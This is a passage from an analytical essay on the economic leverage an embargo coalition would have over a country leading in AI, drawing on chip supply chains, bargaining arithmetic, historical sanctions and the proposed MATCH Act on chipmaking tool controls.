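If trade stopped, both the leader and the embargo coalition would lose something, so either could threaten to stop it. A side's leverage is the harm it can do by stopping trade, less the harm it suffers itself, over the time both can wait. If a cut-off costs the leader $h_L(t)$ and the coalition $h_C(t)$ at time *t*, the coalition's leverage is

$$\int_0^W \left[h_L(t)-h_C(t)\right]dt$$

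Here *W* is how long the less patient side can hold out. If the coalition would give up after two years, withholding a machine that takes ten years to replace gives it no more leverage than withholding one that takes three.

*Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) calculates how much each side would lose if trade ended between any two of 80 economies. It assumes that buyers and sellers replace some of the lost trade with other partners but can't replace 30% of it in the short run. Ending all trade between the United States and China would cost China 1.37% of its economic activity and the United States 0.56%. By this measure, the United States has leverage over each of its 79 partners. These include the Netherlands, but the model's industries, like those in Binder's tables, are too broad to show Dutch control of EUV machines. The model also cuts trade between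 only two countries at a time, so each can still trade with everyone else, which a coalition would prevent.

### Control of hubs

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use the term "weaponised interdependence" for the coercive power that comes from controlling the hubs of global networks. As Akimitsu summarises their account, a government with legal authority over a hub can shut its adversaries out (the chokepoint effect) or learn from what passes through it (the panopticon effect). The US government has done both in finance. It cut Russian banks off from the payment messaging system SWIFT, and it pressed the bank HSBC to disclose transactions linked to Huawei.

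*A Framework for Geoeconomics*, by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), turns this kind of power into a formal model. A dominant country gets many suppliers to threaten a customer together, so that a customer that cheats one of them loses them all. The customer accepts the dominant country's demands as long as it is still better off than if it refused. In the main version of the model, a customer that refuses can go on trading on the old terms. An extension lets the dominant country cut it off, which is closer to an embargo. The most costly demand that the customer would accept is then

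$$V_{\text{trade}}-V_{\text{no trade}}$$

where *V* is the value of the customer's business with and without the supplies. A leader that can replace its imports faster has a higher $V_{\text{no trade}}$, so the coalition can demand less.

Joint threats matter most when suppliers can replace each other. A leader could probably cope with losing either TSMC or Samsung, but losing both would be much worse. Without Zeiss's mirrors, it couldn't build EUV machines, so losing Trumpf's lasers too would change little.

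*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), by the same three economists, argues that power over a target falls quickly once the target has even a small alternative source. Controlling 95% of an input leaves the target almost no choice, but controlling 85% leaves it real options. The production function used for German gas gives a similar result if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and the input is 1% of costs. Losing 95% of the supply lowers output by 16%, while losing 85% lowers it by only 5%. At an elasticity of 0.1, however, output falls by 92% and 75%. A small alternative supplier therefore protects the target only if buyers can economise on the input or the supplier can expand quickly, and neither is likely in the first months of a chip embargo.

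*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) criticises explanations based on a country's place in a network for ignoring politics inside the target country. For example, an embargo might strengthen the target's government at home and make it less willing to give in.

### What the coalition could cut off

The table ranks the coalition's main threats by how soon they would slow the leader's growth. The American column covers an embargo by every other country, and the Chinese column covers one by the United States and its allies. The timings are rough judgements.

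| When growth would slow | American leader | Chinese leader |
|---|---|---|
| Within weeks | AI processors from Taiwan, with South Korean memory | Computing rented abroad; licensed Nvidia chips |
| Within months | Photoresist; rare-earth magnets; lithography machines for new fabs | Photoresist; foreign HBM; lithography machines for new fabs |
| After a few years | Spare parts for lithography machines | Spare parts for lithography machines |
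| When robots do much of the work | Transformers, machine tools and robot parts | Iron ore and the most precise machine tools |

A coalition that expected to hold together for only a year would have to rely on withholding chips and materials, because losing these would hurt the leader soonest. Lithography machines would matter more to a coalition that expected to last longer, because the leader would need years to replace them.

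China already faces the possible loss of rented computing. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that data centres abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Rented chips are a poor buffer against an embargo because China would need about 13 months of growth at 30% a year to recover from losing a quarter of its computing.

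The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the American rule of November 2026 applies above the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Operators that already provide more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, so Chinese companies might still be able to rent smaller amounts at many unconnected sites. That could be enough to answer users' questions but not to train a large model.

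The rule also helps Washington monitor who uses the data centre, because suppliers have to keep records showing who owns its customers. National Law Review explains that missing information counts as a warning sign suppliers must resolve. Officials will decide on licences case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Washington could therefore use approvals as concessions in talks with Beijing without changing the rule.

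### What the leader could cut off

Cutting off AI services would probably be the leader's fastest threat. The closest real case began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees (Fortune, 2026), and the company responded by disabling both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of this kind of export control on an AI model. The department withdrew the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

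According to Anthropic, officials were concerned that users could get around the safeguards on some cybersecurity tasks. The government was not trying to extract concessions from other countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government never published the order. The case still shows that a government can cut off a model abroad within a day, and that the cut-off can hurt its own citizens if the company can't quickly separate them from foreigners.

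The 18-day suspension is weak evidence of how much harm a longer one would do, because customers could still use older Claude models and other companies' models. If German factories depended on American AI to direct their workers, as Davidson imagines, losing it could halt production within hours. A coalition could limit the damage by keeping its own AI ready, even if that AI was several months behind. Models that anyone can download would also help, because the leader could not take back copies people already had.

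An American leader could also withhold chip designs, design software and chipmaking tools. A supplier can quickly cut off software that needs a key to run, and American rules from December 2024 already cover some of these keys, according to Squire Patton Boggs. But the coalition's fabs could keep making chips from existing designs without American permission. A Chinese leader's main threat would be to withhold refined minerals, magnets, batteries and robot parts.

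New medicines and machines might become more important as AI speeds up research. The coalition could copy many drugs if it ignored the leader's patents, since a drug's formula is often public. Machines would be harder to copy, especially if they needed new materials or constant help from the leader's AI.

The United States could make a strong threat to withhold financial services, but China could not. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies control 80% to 90% or more of financial services in many countries. The United States would control less if those allies joined an embargo against it. Its financial sanctions could still disrupt trade among coalition members, because many of them use dollars to pay each other.

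The leader could also close its market. In Bhattathiripad and Veetil's US-China case, about three fifths of China's loss comes from lost customers, while the American loss comes mostly from missing inputs. A leader with 60% of world output would be an even more important customer. But losing customers would hurt a coalition less if it could use its factories to build up its own AI and robot industries.

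### A bargain with numbers

A simple example shows how the leader's replacement time changes the terms of a deal. Suppose the leader starts with 60 of the world's 100 units of yearly output and the coalition has the other 40. They compare their total output over the next ten years with and without trade:

- With trade, the leader grows 30% a year, and the coalition grows 20% because it can use the leader's AI.
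- Without trade, the leader's output stays flat for *R* years, its replacement time, and then grows 30% a year. The coalition grows 3% a year throughout.

A growth rate of 30% is well below Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy.

With trade, the leader produces about 3,320 units over the decade and the coalition 1,250. Without it, the coalition produces 470, a loss of about 770. A leader with a ten-year replacement time produces only 600, a loss of about 2,720. The leader would therefore pay to keep trade going. If both sides gain equally from the deal compared with no trade, the payment *P* satisfies

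$$\Delta_L-P=\Delta_C+P$$

where Δ is each side's loss without trade. Solving for *P* gives

$$P=\frac{\Delta_L-\Delta_C}{2}$$

The payment is half the coalition's leverage. The table shows how it changes with the leader's replacement time:

| Replacement time | Leader's loss without trade | Coalition's leverage | Payment to the coalition | Coalition's share of ten-year output after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
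| 10 years | 2,720 | 1,950 | 980 | 49% |
| 5 years | 2,320 | 1,550 | 770 | 44% |
| 3 years | 1,770 | 1,000 | 500 | 38% |
| 1 year | 770 | About 0 | About 0 | 27% |

If the leader needs ten years to replace its imports, it gives up 29% of its output to the coalition over the decade. If it needs one year, it gives up nothing, because a cut-off would cause both sides equal losses. If it needs less than a year, the coalition would have to pay the leader.

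The coalition would do better with advanced AI of its own. If it could grow 20% a year with or without trade, it would lose nothing from a cut-off, and the payment would be 1,360 if replacement took ten years and 380 if it took one. Developing its own AI could therefore be worth as much to the coalition as keeping control of a chokepoint.

These payoffs count only total output, but governments might care more about who ends up with most of it. Not counting payments, the leader would have 77% of world output after ten years of trade. After ten years of an embargo by a coalition without its own AI, the leader would have 53% if the replacement time is ten years, 81% if it is five and 92% if it is one. Such an embargo would therefore increase the leader's share unless replacement took more than about six years. If the coalition could grow 20% a year on its own, an embargo would lower the leader's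 share to 47% at a replacement time of five years and to 72% at one year.

### Threatening early or late

The coalition's leverage is probably greatest before the leader's growth is obvious, because the leader has built few substitutes and other countries don't yet rely on its AI. But governments have little reason to risk an embargo at that stage, when most economists don't expect explosive growth. By the time the growth shows up in official statistics, both advantages may be disappearing.

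In the example, cutting the replacement time from ten years to five lowers the payment by only a fifth, while cutting it from five years to one eliminates the payment. The coalition might therefore notice little loss of leverage during the first half of the leader's preparations, then lose nearly all of it within a few years. This pattern depends partly on the ten-year horizon, because a leader that stalled for even five years would miss the years when its economy would have been largest.

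Threatening early gives the leader a reason to prepare. After seizing Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a fairly muted effect. They also used language models to analyse earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese companies responded to American chip controls by doing more research and development. That supports the idea that threats speed up replacement, though it doesn't show by how many years.

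Suppose replacement would take the leader ten years of full effort, and the embargo comes in five years. If an early threat made the leader start at once, it would have five years of work left when the embargo began. If the coalition said nothing and the leader did only a year's worth of work in that time, it would have nine years left. With the payoffs unchanged, the coalition could then demand 970 instead of 770. But staying quiet would not help if the leader was already preparing in secret.

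Selling more could also slow the leader's preparations. American Affairs makes this argument about Chinese toolmakers. In 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended chip sales to China on the same grounds, saying they would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The remark backfired. Chinese officials told companies not to buy the Nvidia chips on offer, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Clayton and colleagues suggest a dominant country should instead commit to limits on its use of coercion, so that others feel less need to build alternatives. A coalition that wanted to keep the option of a full embargo would find it hard to make this commitment convincing.

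An early deal has a similar weakness. The leader could promise ten years of payments, keep importing while it built its own lithography machines, and stop paying once it no longer needed the coalition. The coalition would want something the leader couldn't take back. Copies of the leader's AI models would be safer than online access, which Anthropic's customers lost in a day, but the coalition would also need enough chips of its own to run the copies.

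## Whether other states would impose an embargo and keep it

Each government in an embargo coalition decides for itself whether to sell to the leader. For an embargo to work, enough governments would have to see the danger in time to act, agree on a response, and put future security ahead of present income. They would then have to stop one another from cheating and withstand the leader's retaliation. Past embargoes suggest that governments can do this for a narrow list of goods when a powerful state organises the effort. A full embargo on the world's fastest-growing economy would be far harder to maintain, especially if that economy were the United States.

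### Noticing and agreeing in time

If the United States grew at 30% a year, it would need almost five years to reach half of world output, but other governments would probably spend the first year or two arguing about whether the growth was real and would last. Chip orders and electricity use would show the growth sooner than official output figures, but would be easier to dismiss as a bubble.

Agreement takes time too, even among close allies. When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, it acted alone. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* explains that the policy could last only if the Dutch and Japanese joined, because their companies make tools that American companies don't and could take over the sales that American companies gave up. The three governments reached a deal in January 2023, and Japan's rules took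 effect that July and the Netherlands' that September. Over those roughly 11 months, an economy growing at 30% a year would expand by 27%, and one doubling every year would expand by 89%.

Governments that agree about a danger can also disagree about the remedy. McGuire told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that controls on chipmaking tools are America's most decisive leverage over China. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that tighter controls would make China develop competing machines sooner. ASML has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but *American Affairs* makes much the same argument.

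### The temptation to keep trading

Suppose that stopping the leader is worth 10 points to every state, including those that did nothing to help, and that trading with the leader is worth 3 points to the state that trades. The table shows one state's payoff.

| This state's choice | Enough others abstain | Too few others abstain | This state tips the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the embargo | 10 | 0 | 10 |
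| Trades with the leader | 13 | 3 | 3 |

The state is better off trading unless its own choice decides whether the embargo succeeds, so it should join only if it sees more than a 30% chance of being decisive. If every state reasons this way, they all trade and get 3 points each, although they would all prefer the 10 points from a successful embargo. This is the free-rider problem. The temptation to trade is probably stronger in reality than in the table, because the leader would pay more for imports when fewer countries were willing to sell.

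In 2023, the Dutch and Japanese feared that if they left the Chinese market, foreign competitors would take their place, according to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*.

States that deal with each other for decades can often sustain an embargo by each keeping to it only as long as the others do. That works less well here. If the leader's growth could decide the outcome within a few years, a state that cheats has little future cooperation to lose.

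### One supplier or twenty

The number of states that must refuse to sell depends on the good. The table assumes that the United States is the leader and that each supplier country has an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others.

| Good | Who must refuse | Chance of a complete cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | The Netherlands or Germany | 96% |
| Advanced photoresist | Japan | 80% |
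| Silicon wafers | Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea | 41% |
| A common good that 20 countries export | All 20 | 1% |

An EUV machine needs both Dutch assembly and German mirrors, so either country can cut off the supply. For goods that many countries make, one country that keeps selling can maintain some supply, and it can expand production if the price is high enough. The 80% figure is only an illustration, and real governments would watch each other before deciding, which could lead them all to join or all to stay out.

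Smuggling would weaken an embargo on gallium more than one on EUV machines. Any country that can buy gallium can easily resell it in secret, but an EUV machine is much harder to hide and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running.

But the leader can also break a coalition with few essential members cheaply, by buying one of them off. In the ten-year bargaining example, a leader with a five-year replacement time lost about 2,320 units of output without trade. The Netherlands produces roughly 1% of world output, or one unit a year on that scale. The leader could offer the Dutch ten years of their national output for less than half a per cent of that loss. The other members would have to outbid that offer, or convince the Dutch that the leader wouldn't keep its promise once it could make its own machines.

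### Income now, security later

A state that joins an embargo gives up income immediately to avoid a loss that may come years later. Let *G* be its yearly gain from trading with the leader, *L* the yearly loss it would suffer forever if the leader came to dominate it, and *T* the number of years before that loss begins. If its participation has a probability *p* of preventing the loss, and it discounts the future at a rate *r* per year, joining is worthwhile when

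$$pL > G\left[(1+r)^{T}-1\right]$$

Suppose the gain is 10% of national output, the loss is 20%, and the wait is ten years. A state certain that its participation will be decisive should join if its discount rate is below 11.6%. The limit falls to 7.2% if it sees a 50% chance of being decisive, and to 1.8% if it sees a 10% chance. A government facing an election in two years may well discount the future more steeply than that.

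A state with its own advanced AI would be more willing to join an embargo, because it would have less to gain from the leader's AI. Fear could also raise *L* far above 20%, because a government that expected to lose its independence might accept almost any economic cost to keep it.

### How often sanctions succeed

In the best-known dataset on sanctions, Gary Hufbauer and his co-authors judge 34% of 204 episodes between 1914 and 2000 at least partly successful (*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, 2007 edition). The rate was 51% when the aim was a modest change of policy and 31% when it was to weaken the target's military potential, the aim most like slowing a leading country's growth.

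Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition of the Hufbauer team's study and accepted only five. He argued that force had settled the dispute in 18 of the others. Hufbauer's team replied that sanctions can contribute to a result without causing it alone. Daniel Drezner raised the opposite problem, that a dataset of imposed sanctions leaves out cases where the threat alone worked.

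The Global Sanctions Data Base, whose first version covered 729 cases from 1950 to 2016, shows that the success rate of sanctions rose until 1995 and has fallen since. Most of its assessments of success are based on official statements, and governments tend to report that their own policies have worked.

Researchers also disagree about whether coalitions make sanctions more effective. Hufbauer's team found no clear benefit from having more countries take part. Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan, using a different dataset, found that sanctions by several states succeed more often. Drezner's explanation is that improvised coalitions tend to break up, while those backed by an international organisation do better because the organisation can discourage members from leaving.

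All these rates are a rough guide to an embargo on a leading country. They mostly count whether the target gave in, and an embargo could slow the leading country's growth without any concession. In most of Hufbauer's cases, the sender's economy was also more than ten times as large as the target's, whereas a country that was overtaking the rest of the world would be a much stronger target.

### Japan, the Soviet bloc and Russia

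In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile did the same. US officials then refused to release the dollars Japan needed to pay for oil, which turned the freeze into a full oil embargo. Japan had been getting about 80% of its oil from the United States and most of the rest from the Dutch East Indies, so three governments were enough to cut off nearly all its supply.

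The embargo failed as a policy because it cut Japan off so effectively that Japan went to war. Japan had perhaps two years of oil in stock, and its leaders decided to seize the East Indies before it ran out. They attacked Pearl Harbor less than five months after the freeze. A leading country that had months of photoresist left and needed years to make its own might reason the same way, particularly if AI had also given it better weapons.

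The longest-lasting coalition was CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc from 1950 until 1994. It had no treaty, could not punish anyone, and made decisions unanimously. It lasted partly because its members feared the Soviet Union and relied on American protection. They also gave up little trade, since the bloc was a small customer.

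Even so, members kept pressing for a shorter list and found ways around it. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg secretly supplied machine tools and controls that helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy had accepted a shared list for three decades, but they would not let Washington extend it on its own, and they told their companies to honour the contracts. Reagan withdrew the order within five months, and the pipeline was built.

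Large economies that stay out of an embargo can replace much of the lost trade, as they have with Russia since 2022. EU exports to Russia fell from about €89 billion in 2021 to €38 billion in 2023, while Chinese exports to Russia rose from $68 billion to $111 billion, making up for about two thirds of the fall in value. Russia's share of India's oil imports rose from about 2% to more than a third by 2023. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of goods it needed for weapons, such as chips, were only 10% below their earlier level. Many of these goods came from Western companies through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

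Despite sanctions, Russian output fell by just over 1% in 2022 and grew by about 4% the next year. The sanctions still made many imports slower and more expensive to get, and military spending accounted for much of the growth. But Russia could keep its economy going with ordinary chips and machines, which many countries sell, whereas an AI-driven economy would need inputs that very few countries can supply.

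### The coalition on chipmaking tools

The controls on chipmaking tools for China are the closest thing today to an embargo coalition against an AI power. They began in 2019, when the Dutch government blocked the sale of an EUV machine. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the pro-Trump newsletter amuse on X, the machine contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale alone. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and American officials shared an intelligence assessment. The Dutch export licence then lapsed.

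The wider deal of January 2023 also came from quiet pressure at the top. President Biden met Rutte and the Japanese prime minister separately that month (Fortune, 2023). Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) said that the governments did not plan to announce the deal. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* reports that officials called it more of an "understanding" than a formal deal, and describes Washington's decision to go first as a gamble that succeeded. Secrecy probably made it easier for the Dutch and Japanese to join without provoking China, and it also left each government to write its own rules.

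Those rules didn't match. In 2024, Chinese chipmakers legally bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers, 66% more than in 2022, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*, which cites a congressional investigation set out in full in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. China bought most of the immersion DUV machines ASML sold that year. As Washington tightened its rules on American companies, ASML and Tokyo Electron sold much more to Chinese companies that the United States had restricted, according to The Standard's *US report says European giant others sell to Chinese military linked companies*. The United States also granted licences to sell tools to SMIC after blacklisting it.

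Chip toolmakers had a lot to lose from restrictions on sales to China. The country accounted for 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024 and 36% each of ASML's and Applied Materials', according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

The controls also leave a gap in servicing. American toolmakers may not service machines in China's advanced fabs, but the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Meanwhile, China has built up a buffer of chipmaking equipment. Its fabs now have at least 340 deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to one estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

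The coalition's restrictions have therefore worked best where one government could block the sale, while some sales have got through where three governments had to apply the same rules, as the free-rider argument would predict.

### Washington changes its mind

The organiser of a coalition can also defect. American policy on selling AI chips to China has reversed several times since 2025.

| Date | Decision |
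|---|---|
| April 2025 | The US government blocks sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls |
| July 2025 | It allows them again |
| December 2025 | Congress drops the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority |
| December 2025 | The government approves sales of the faster H200 |
| November 2026 | It restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres |

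Phenomenal World attributes the July reversal to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The US government took 25% of the revenue from H200 sales, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies (Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026)). An ally that is losing sales to uphold a common policy has reason to resent such exceptions and to ask for its own.

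### The MATCH Act

Congress is trying to make both Washington and its allies more consistent. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would write the tool controls into law and press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt equivalent ones. U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the version introduced in April, works in steps:

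- Within 60 days, officials list the tools and Chinese plants to restrict. The list must include every immersion DUV machine.
- They ask allies to restrict the same tools, and to refuse licences for servicing equipment in the listed plants.
- If an ally hasn't complied after 150 days, the United States applies the controls to that ally's companies itself. Officials can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
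- If an ally complies and later relaxes its rules, the American controls return within 60 days.

Under the bill, the United States would claim authority over foreign tools that contain any American parts or rely on American technology. ASML could hardly ignore this, because its light sources come from San Diego. The bill would thus penalize free-riders instead of letting them profit, which CoCom never managed to do. The bill requires officials to assess incentives for allies but provides no money for them. Replacing all of ASML's Chinese revenue in 2025 would have cost less than 0.05% of American GDP.

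The House committee that approved the bill on 22 April lengthened the deadline for allies to 240 days, with a possible extension of 60 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). The Senate version keeps the 150 days and the 90-day extension (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026). Both House texts expire after five years, although ChinaTalk expects the act to make controls nearly permanent.

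As of 4 December 2026 the act was not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval it needed had agreed the day before to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators had softened the servicing ban so that toolmakers could service restricted machines with American permission. An administration could still refuse every request, or approve them all. Hindustan Times and the House committee both give the allies' deadline as eight months. If the president signed the bill at the end of December, that deadline would fall in late August 2027, almost 17 months after the bill's introduction.

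The Dutch foreign minister said in Beijing in November that his government was working to prevent the bill's passage, and the trade minister said that "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. The European Commission also wants Congress to drop the bill. The dispute resembles the one over the Soviet pipeline, but the United States has more leverage this time because ASML can't easily replace its American parts. ASML also expects China to provide only about 20% of its sales in 2026, so complying would cost it less than it would have two years ago.

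Critics of the act reasonably argue that it would do harm elsewhere. Hindustan Times reports that China makes about two thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and couldn't expand production without new DUV machines. Buyers in the coalition's countries would pay more. A lithography specialist quoted in the article warns that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines in China, Chinese rivals could hire its local staff and take the machines apart.

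### Would fear be enough?

If China were the leading country, an embargo against it would build on existing institutions. The United States could organise the embargo, punish defectors and protect members, most of which already depend on US defence. China would retaliate by restricting exports of minerals and manufactured parts. This would hurt some members more than others, so the coalition would need to share stocks and compensate the worst affected. Countries outside the coalition, such as Brazil and India, would probably keep selling China iron ore and other common goods.

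If the United States led, the same defence ties would work against an embargo. Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany all rely on American security guarantees, and Taiwan relies on American weapons. To join an embargo, they would have to cut off their protector, perhaps alongside China, which several of them fear more. The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act shows that an ally will resist American orders to stop selling to other countries, but refusing to sell to the United States would be a much bigger step.

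Governments might also prefer to share in the growth rather than fight over it. They could buy cheap medicines and robots from the leader, and tax the factories its companies built in their countries. By the time this looked like a bad deal, their hospitals and industries might depend on the leader's AI. Phenomenal World argues that AI is especially hard to replace once it is built into critical systems, and that countries outside the United States and China are leasing access to AI instead of gaining the skills to build their own. It cites Brazil and Kenya as countries whose efforts to develop through AI have left them dependent or disappointed.

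Still, states have sometimes accepted heavy losses to avoid domination. Britain fought on in 1940, although a settlement with Germany would have reduced its losses, at least for a while. If the leader's growth threatened to make every other country permanently powerless, even its allies might conclude that its protection was no longer worth having. They would be more likely to join an embargo if the leader had already used its strength against them, through tariffs, territorial demands or a sudden suspension of AI services.

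Middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but no prospect of leading in AI, could side with a superpower or act together. *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (Alex Amadori and colleagues, 2025) calls the first option the "Vassal's Wager", in which a country sides with a superpower and hopes that it wins and then respects its ally's independence. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the same researchers, proposes a coalition that uses its combined economic weight to deter even the superpowers. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made a more general case for joint action, arguing that a middle power negotiating alone with a dominant one does so from weakness.

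A coalition of the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have real leverage over the United States, because its members control so much of the chip supply chain. It could stop the supply of EUV machines without help from Brazil or India. But its members have never prepared to use that leverage against Washington, and they would first need a plan for their own defence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival states to turn to sabotage or force instead.
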